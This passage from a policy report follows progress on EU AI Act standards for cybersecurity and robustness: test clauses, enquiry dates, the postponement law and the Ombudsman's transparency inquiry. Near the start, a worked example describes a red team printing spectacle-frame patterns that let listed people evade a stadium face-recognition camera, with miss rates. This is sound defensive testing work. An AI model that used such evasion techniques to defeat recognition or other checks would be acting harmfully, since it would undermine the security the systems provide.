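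Under Clause 10, the provider then chooses measures against evasion. It retrains the model on partly covered faces and adds a detector for unusual patterns. When the detector flags one, a steward checks the visitor's identity card. The provider plans to add any new pattern to its training pictures. A second check at the entrance to the stands limits the harm if someone gets past the first.

For clause 11, a team that did not build the system has two weeks and full access to the model. The team designs spectacle frames for 100 volunteers whose photographs are on the list, and each volunteer walks past the camera once. The old version of the system missed 62 volunteers, while the new one misses 9. The new version also raises 14 false alarms among 10,000 ordinary visitors, so it passes. Because the test uses only 100 volunteers, the true miss rate could be as high as about 15 per cent (at 95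 per cent confidence).

Clause 12 covers the documentation, including the instructions for use. An assessor might find the following evidence in the provider's file:

| Clause | Evidence | What the assessor still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Description of the site and list of assets | Whether the provider left anything important out |
| 7 and 8 | Scores for partly covered faces; description of the likely attacker | Whether a better-equipped attacker is likely |
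| 9 | Limits on misses and false alarms, with reasons | Whether 10 misses in 100 are acceptable |
| 10 | Training records, detector settings and instructions for stewards | Whether stewards follow the instructions on a busy evening |
| 11 | Test plan dated before the test, the printed patterns and all results | Whether another team would find a more effective pattern |
| 12 | Test results and remaining weaknesses in the instructions for use | Whether a stadium manager would understand them |

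The assessor could check most of this from documents alone. CEN-CENELEC's quality management draft defines verification as confirming with objective evidence that a product or process meets specified requirements, and that evidence can come from document reviews as well as tests. For the printed frames, it would be better to repeat at least part of the test. The patterns are in the file, and a few volunteers could show within an hour whether the camera recognises them.

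### The enquiry and its outcome

The enquiry opened more than eight months after 27 August 2025, the due date listed in the iTeh Standards catalogue. If the Commission followed its plan to assess each draft before enquiry, it had already reviewed the rewritten text, but no assessment is public.

National standards bodies gave people about two months to comment. The Finnish body, SFS (2026), accepted comments from 10 May to 9 July, Lithuania's standards body from 15 May to 14 July, and DIN until 15 July. The project page of Serbia's standards body gives 6 July as the end of the enquiry, but that date was probably provisional, since DIN accepted comments for another nine days. SFS's event page, *Public Enquiry Seminar* (2026), advertised an hour-long webinar on 22 June at which Nordic standards bodies presented the draft and explained how to comment.

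The comments are not public. The Lithuanian page showed none in June, and the British page, BSI's *Artificial intelligence — Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*, showed none in mid-July. People may still have objected, because BSI also accepted comments by email, and national committees discuss and submit their own. In Germany, Seyerlein-Klug leads the group that collects them. This gives German commenters someone who knows the draft very well, but who also convenes the working group that has to respond to their criticism.

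The people directly involved have probably known the result since the summer. Under CEN's rules, its management centre compiles the votes and comments one business day after the deadline and sends them to national members, partner organisations, the Commission and the committee's leaders. The committee must then examine every comment and decide how to handle it, including comments from countries that voted in favour. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed prEN 18282 as under development in July, and StandICT.eu still listed it as a draft in November.

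A negative vote would not necessarily cause a long delay. ETUC reported that the quality management draft failed its enquiry in January 2026 because it had too few votes, both by number of countries and by population. The draft also drew 1,288 comments, which the working group planned to settle at a five-day meeting in March. CEN and CENELEC still adopted the standard on 12 July, less than six months after the failed vote. If the cybersecurity standard took as long after mid-July, it would be adopted around the end of December, close to the catalogue's forecast of 12 January 2027. But attack tests may cause more disagreement than company procedures, and the forecast dates from June, before the comments had arrived.

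The next steps depend on the vote. The Lithuanian page lists a formal vote after the enquiry, but CEN and CENELEC could skip it and publish the standard directly under the October 2025 exception, which leaves the comments for the next version. Under a stricter general reform planned for early 2027, direct publication will be possible only if the committee has considered all comments and agreed no technical changes, according to CEN's *Improving the EN Development Process*.

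The Commission's request, M/613, also leaves little time. It expires on 28 February 2027, less than seven weeks after the forecast publication date. After publication, the Commission would still have to assess and cite the standard, which took about three months for the quality management standard.

On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Publishing the enquiry comments on prEN 18282 and the committee's answers would be a useful start. Outside specialists could then see whether anyone had questioned the acceptance criteria, and how WG 5 had replied, before the Commission decided whether to cite the standard.

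## The robustness standard and the postponed law, 2026

The robustness standard fell further behind in 2026. WG 4 had planned to open its draft on accuracy and robustness to public comment on 11 February, but the enquiry did not open. In August JTC 21 registered robustness as a separate project, prEN 18229-5, which has no public draft. By then the EU had postponed the Article 15 duties, by sixteen months for the uses in Annex III, because the standards and other compliance tools were not ready. The first AI Act standard to be cited in the Official Journal, in October, covers quality management and does not help a provider show that its system resists faults or attacks.

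### From one framework to five parts

WG 4 originally planned to cover half of the Commission's request in a single document. StandICT.eu's call for experts, *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, lists the document's five subjects as logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. National experts received a working draft of the document, the AI Trustworthiness Framework, on 12 November 2024 and had four weeks to comment, according to StandICT.eu's *Provide comments on WD prEN AI Trustworthiness Framework* (2024). The committee has since divided the framework twice.

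| Subject | November 2024 | 2025 | From 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | Single framework | Part 1 | Part 1 |
| Transparency | Single framework | Part 1 | Part 2 |
| Human oversight | Single framework | Part 1 | Part 3 |
| Accuracy | Single framework | Part 2 | Part 4 |
| Robustness | Single framework | Part 2 | Part 5 |

According to the Serbian standards catalogue (ISS, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2025), the comment period for the old Part 2 closed on 6 January 2026, which fits the committee ballot that WG 4 was starting in December. The project reached stage 30.99, the end of the committee stage, on 5 May. Codes for the enquiry stage begin with 40, so the enquiry planned for February had not opened by then.

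The second division probably dates from that spring. In an older Serbian entry, ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229* (2025), Part 1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight. When Part 1 went to enquiry in May 2026, the cover of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) gave its title as only "Logging". In July, Portail Qualité listed Part 2 as transparency and Part 3 as human oversight, with no part for accuracy or robustness. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026), a survey of the AI standards dated 10 July, also omitted both subjects. They reappeared on 4 August, which DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives as the start date for Part 5, on robustness. DIN gives the same start date for Part 4, on accuracy.

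Some catalogues still use the old title for Part 2. StandICT.eu listed it as the transparency standard by 10 August, but in mid-November DIN still listed it as "Accuracy and robustness", above a description of a transparency standard. DIN was also selling a draft under the old title, dated January 2027. This is probably the transparency draft, since DIN lists accuracy and robustness as separate projects. Anyone who wants it for Article 15 may want to check which draft it is before ordering.

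JTC 21's reasons for the second division are not public, but the order of the parts suggests one. Parts 1 to 5 now match items 3 to 7 of the Commission's request, which are logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. In M/613 the Commission asks for a harmonised standard on each subject, and in February 2025 it had found problems with the drafts' structure and scope. Speed may have mattered too, as it did in the first division, because a dispute over robustness tests can no longer delay the logging standard.

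Under the scope DIN published in 2025, the old Part 2 was to contain general requirements and "a method to contextualize" them for particular domains or applications. The newer scope of Part 4, as given by StandICT.eu, covers terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance on accuracy, but does not mention such a method. DIN has published no scope for Part 5. If the robustness text also omits the method, JTC 21 will find it harder to answer critics who argue that robustness depends on context.

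Separating accuracy from robustness creates a risk because testers often measure robustness as a loss of accuracy. Suppose 10,000 people pass the stadium camera, ten of whom are banned. The camera normally recognises nine of the ten, but in low sun it recognises four. Its recognition rate for banned visitors drops from 90 to 40 per cent, but the share of all visitors it classifies correctly drops by only 0.05 percentage points. If Part 4 used the recognition rate for banned visitors and Part 5 used the share of all visitors classified correctly, the camera would look almost perfectly robust. M/613 requires JTC 21 to keep the standards coherent, which it must now do across two documents that may progress at different speeds.

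The new projects have no public timetable. Drafting need not start again, since WG 4 had already put its text on both subjects through a committee ballot. But the quality management standard took about a year from enquiry to legal effect. At that pace, the robustness enquiry would have to open by early December 2026 for the standard to take effect by 2 December 2027, when Article 15 begins to apply to Annex III systems. The process could be faster if the draft passed its enquiry vote and skipped the formal vote.

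Even then, providers would have little or no time to apply the standard before the duties began, far less than the twelve months Kilian and colleagues thought they needed. The Commission will probably also have to extend its request, which expires in February 2027, or issue another, as it did in 2025.

### AESIA's advice in the meantime

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has written a guide to robustness for providers who cannot wait for the standards. *Companies developing compliance with requirements* (2025) came out of Spain's regulatory sandbox trial and was revised on 10 December 2025. It is not legally binding, and AESIA planned to update it as the standards developed and after the EU amended the AI Act. The guide names prEN 18229-2 as the future basis for assessing accuracy and robustness, but that number now refers to the transparency standard.

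AESIA treats robustness as the preservation of accuracy. A system should stay as accurate throughout its life as it was in testing, particularly on inputs that fall within its intended use but were not in the training or validation data. It should also be able to detect when it is operating outside its intended use. If the provider cannot adequately guarantee robustness, the system must be ready to stop in a controlled way.

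This follows the Act's recitals, but stopping is not always safe. If the stadium camera shuts down whenever the sun is too low and nobody takes over, banned visitors can walk in. The provider would need to arrange for stewards to check identity cards at that gate, and the stadium would need enough stewards to do it. AESIA therefore gives duties to both the provider and the organisation that uses the system.

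The guide breaks robustness down into five properties:

- Reliability is the consistency of a system's estimates over repeated measurement.
- Stability limits how far the output may change when the input varies within a set range.
- Sensitivity also concerns the change in output, usually with a numerical limit. An AI-controlled insulin pump, for instance, must stay within the manufacturer's recommended doses.
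- Relevance concerns how strongly each input affects the output, so that a person can check whether the system is right for the right reasons.
- Reachability applies to systems that act over several steps, and concerns whether they can reach their goals and avoid failure states.

Checking relevance would be useful for the stadium camera because it could reveal that the model depends too heavily on the area around the eyes.

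AESIA also works through a test for a system that sorts complaints into true and false. In the risk analysis, the worst error is classifying a true complaint as false, because nobody would then deal with it properly. The provider takes equal numbers of true and false complaints from its verification data. It then makes new versions of each by randomly changing 5 per cent of the words, using a general list of Spanish words, and measures how the system's output varies.

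A provider could run this test in an afternoon, and it would expose a system that relied on a few keywords. But ten random substitutions in a 200-word complaint will often produce nonsense, and occasionally they will change the meaning enough to make a different answer correct. Real complainants are more likely to misspell words or describe the same event differently. Like other random tests, this one also gives little information about whether someone could rewrite a false complaint until the system accepts it. Given the risk analysis, the provider should count true complaints that the system relabels as "false" separately from errors in the other direction, and set a stricter limit for them.

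AESIA illustrates such local tests with a rotated photograph of a car, which closely resembles the illustration in ISO/IEC's standard on formal methods. With no European standard available, the agency has apparently borrowed from the international one. That is a sensible stopgap, but a provider that follows the agency's guide gains no presumption of conformity and may get different advice in another member state.

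### The Commission's plan to tie the duties to the standards

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that would postpone the high-risk duties, then due to begin on 2 August 2026. According to Niestadt (2026) in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, the duties would apply to Annex III systems six months after the Commission confirmed that harmonised standards or other compliance tools were available, and to AI in products covered by Annex I twelve months after that confirmation. If no confirmation came, they would apply on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

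An early start for Annex III systems would therefore have required the Commission to give a confirmation before 2 June 2027. With the robustness standard not yet at enquiry, it could hardly have based one on standards alone. It might have relied on the "other tools", but that would have raised the question of whether guidance on Article 15 could adequately replace a test method. The proposal also left room for dispute if only some standards were ready, for example those on logging and quality management but not the one on robustness.

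Business groups disagreed about how to set the start date for the duties. According to Niestadt, SME United, which represents small firms, wanted it to depend on the standards and official guidance. The telecommunications associations Connect Europe and GSMA wanted the duties to start a full year after the standards arrived. The technology association CCIA Europe preferred fixed dates and proposed the two that the Commission had offered as the latest possible.

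### The law as adopted

The EU chose fixed dates in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). According to the Official Journal of the European Union, Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council adopted its decision on 29 June. The Official Journal published the regulation on 24 July. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives 27 July as the date the regulation entered into force, six days before the original duties would have begun.

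The Commission's backstop dates, 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, are now the only dates. Providers get the longest delay in the proposal even if the standards arrive early, though this is unlikely to make much difference for Article 15. They also know when to be ready. Fixed dates remove an incentive for companies that help draft the standards to slow the work down. Under the original proposal, doing so could have postponed their own legal duties until the backstop dates. Now it would only leave them without a presumption of conformity while the standards are unfinished.

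The adopted law keeps common specifications as an alternative to harmonised standards and gives both an additional use. Under the amended Machinery Regulation, quoted in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026), high-risk AI systems that conform to cited AI Act standards or common specifications are presumed to meet that regulation's essential health and safety requirements. A cited robustness standard, or the lack of one, could therefore also matter to the maker of a factory robot under machinery law.

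The European Commission can still adopt common specifications but does not want to. In its reply to the European Ombudsman of 12 February 2026, it stressed the value of technical rules that reflect the state of the art and a consensus among industry and society. It was considering alternatives for providers and acknowledged that these would have to be available by the time the duties applied, which is now December 2027.

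Common specifications would not be much of a shortcut for robustness. The Commission would face the same questions WG 4 has been working on since 2024, including which disturbances to test and how much loss of performance to allow. It could settle disagreements faster than a committee that works by consensus, but it would need the same evidence.

### Arguments for and against the delay

The main argument for postponement is fairness to providers. Danish Standards reports that the EU wanted companies to have the necessary standards, common specifications and guidelines before the duties began. Without them, a provider might pay for one set of robustness tests in 2026 and then find that the standard required a different set. The Commission also found in its consultations that the lack of standards and the late designation of national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected.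 A provider that needed a notified body might have been unable to find one.

The Commission estimated that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. It did not carry out a separate impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical. Niestadt reports that some stakeholders disputed this. Their objection was reasonable, because postponing a safety requirement by more than a year affects the people whom the systems assess, and an estimate of savings to businesses does not include those effects.

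Before the Commission published its proposal, ANEC (2025), which represents consumers in European standardisation, opposed any delay. It argued that harmonised standards are voluntary and therefore cannot be a precondition for legal duties. It added that companies are used to working under rules while standards evolve, and that the risks to safety and fundamental rights already exist. It also argued that postponement would signal that technical committees can stall the EU's regulatory ambitions.

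ANEC is right about the law. A provider can interpret Article 15 for itself, and much of what the Article requires does not depend on a standard. The maker of the stadium camera could already test it in low sun and with printed frames. But it can't know whether missing one visitor in ten is "appropriate" without a standard or a decision by an authority. The postponement covers the whole of Article 15, so it also delays the duties that providers could already fulfil. A narrower law might have kept the duty to test and document the results while postponing disputes over pass marks, although it would have been harder to draft in the time available.

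ANEC, whose experts sit in all of JTC 21's working groups, attributed the late standards to technical difficulty, but also complained of inefficient management and of poor understanding and "obfuscation" about what the experts had to write and how. It gave no examples, so its complaints are hard to weigh against the other explanations for the delay. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, also objected to the postponement.

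The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor were more favourable to the proposal as a whole. According to Niestadt's summary of their joint opinion, they supported the aim of easing the Act's implementation. The objections Niestadt reports concern other changes: wider use of sensitive personal data to correct bias, weaker duties on AI literacy, and the removal of a registration requirement.

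The registration requirement has some bearing on Article 15. It applied to providers that had concluded their system was not high-risk because it performed only a narrow or procedural task. If the maker of a CV-sorting tool reached that conclusion wrongly, it would see no need to test the tool for hidden instructions, and without a register entry an authority would be less likely to notice the mistake.

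### The first cited standard

On 19 October 2026 the Commission announced that the Official Journal had cited EN 18286, a standard on quality management, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The standard had taken legal effect five days earlier. Danish Standards reports that it had passed a formal vote, so it did not use the shortcut that CEN and CENELEC had created in October 2025.

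JTC 21 had to write this standard because the Commission rejected the obvious alternative, ISO/IEC 42001, which was published in 2023 and sets out a management system for organisations that develop or use AI. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had examined ISO/IEC 42001 and found "foundational differences" from the Act in the concept of risk and in the system's overall objective. The same objection could apply to WG 5's draft, given how it defines cybersecurity risk.

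EN 18286 covers the provider's procedures and, judging by the 2025 draft, gives no presumption of conformity with Article 15. The maker of the stadium camera can now gain a presumption that its procedures, such as those for testing and validation, comply with the Act. If an authority doubts that the camera works in low sun, the maker still has to prove that it does with test results.

The citation does not exempt that maker from an outside assessment either, because the standards on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity are all missing. Unless they are available by December 2027, the maker will need a notified body, which will also have no agreed pass mark to apply.

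### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman on 16 July 2025 about how the AI standards were being made. It had asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and the minutes of one of the committee's working groups. It wanted experts' employers and all working documents to be made public, and consultants to disclose their clients. It also argued that large technology companies dominated the work.

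The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September. In the opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she observed that CEN and CENELEC would have to make broad discretionary choices as well as technical ones. For example, the pass mark for a face recognition camera determines how many dangerous visitors get in and how many innocent visitors stewards stop. Anjinho also found the Commission's earlier claim that it was not responsible for the process difficult to reconcile with recent Court of Justice rulings.

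The European Commission answered that it was responsible for monitoring and review, but not for the technical content. It said that CEN-CENELEC's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert, not their affiliations. On the balance of JTC 21's membership, it cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee's experts. It added that industry had to play a central part because companies have the technical knowledge and are the main users of the standards.

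The figure is less reassuring than it looks, because the results are on the same closed platform and outsiders cannot check how many experts replied or how the questionnaire classified them. An "independent" expert might also be a consultant paid by a technology company, which is why the complainant wanted consultants to name their clients. To partly offset industry influence, the EU gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and the trade union confederation ETUC €366,000 for standardisation work of all kinds.

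The Commission's digital department, DG CONNECT, had told the complainant that it did not receive agendas and minutes directly. But in the same reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission stated that five officials from one of its AI Office units, and a few colleagues elsewhere, have access to JTC 21's folders on the platform. Being able to read a document may not count as holding it under the EU's rules on access to documents, but the Commission, unlike the public, could find out what the minutes contained.

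The Commission and the European Ombudsman also disagreed about the Court's 2024 ruling on access to standards. The Commission did not think the ruling extended to drafts and minutes. On 30 April 2026 the Ombudsman wrote that the Court had not decided whether there might be an overriding public interest in disclosing agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting by 16 June to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to require more openness from the standards bodies.

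The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to her summary of the case, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, and it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. She still encouraged the Commission to press those bodies to make their procedures more transparent, and made a series of suggestions. She made the request public two days later.

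The Commission does not have to follow these suggestions, but for Article 15 even modest openness would help. The minutes of WG 4 might show why robustness became a separate project and when its enquiry will open. The Commission's review of the first cybersecurity draft would show what it considers a testable requirement. In 2025 Anjinho asked to inspect the results of such reviews, and she later thanked the Commission for the "comprehensive documents" it had provided, so her office has probably seen evidence that outside specialists lack. Experts may speak less freely if their employers or competitors can read their remarks, but publishing the reasons for decisions without attributing remarks to individuals would avoid most of this problem.

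### Where the standards stand

As of December 2026, only one AI Act standard has legal effect. Of the drafts that concern Article 15, the one on cybersecurity is the furthest ahead. Danish Standards gives 30 July as the end of that draft's enquiry, twelve weeks after it opened on 7 May. The earlier dates from other countries were probably deadlines for sending comments to national committees. If the draft moves at the pace of the quality management standard, the later date would put its adoption around the end of January 2027, rather than the end of December as previously estimated.

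The table gives the latest public record for each standard. Most entries date from July, so some drafts have probably advanced since.

| Standard | Subject | Latest public status | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | In legal effect since 14 October 2026 | Ingenieros.es, October 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Enquiry until 30 July 2026; result not public | Danish Standards, July 2026 |
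| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | Project registered on 4 August 2026; no enquiry date | DIN, August 2026 |
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | Project registered on 4 August 2026; no enquiry date | DIN, August 2026 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Under development | Portail Qualité, July 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | Draft dated January 2027 on sale under the old title | DIN, November 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Enquiry until 20 August 2026 | Danish Standards, July 2026 |
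| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Enquiry until 30 July 2026 | Danish Standards, July 2026 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | With the Commission; enquiry expected in September 2026 | Danish Standards, July 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | With the Commission; enquiry expected in September 2026 | Danish Standards, July 2026 |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | Under development | Portail Qualité, July 2026 |
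| prEN 18281 | Evaluating the accuracy of computer vision | Enquiry over; new vote to follow | Danish Standards, July 2026 |
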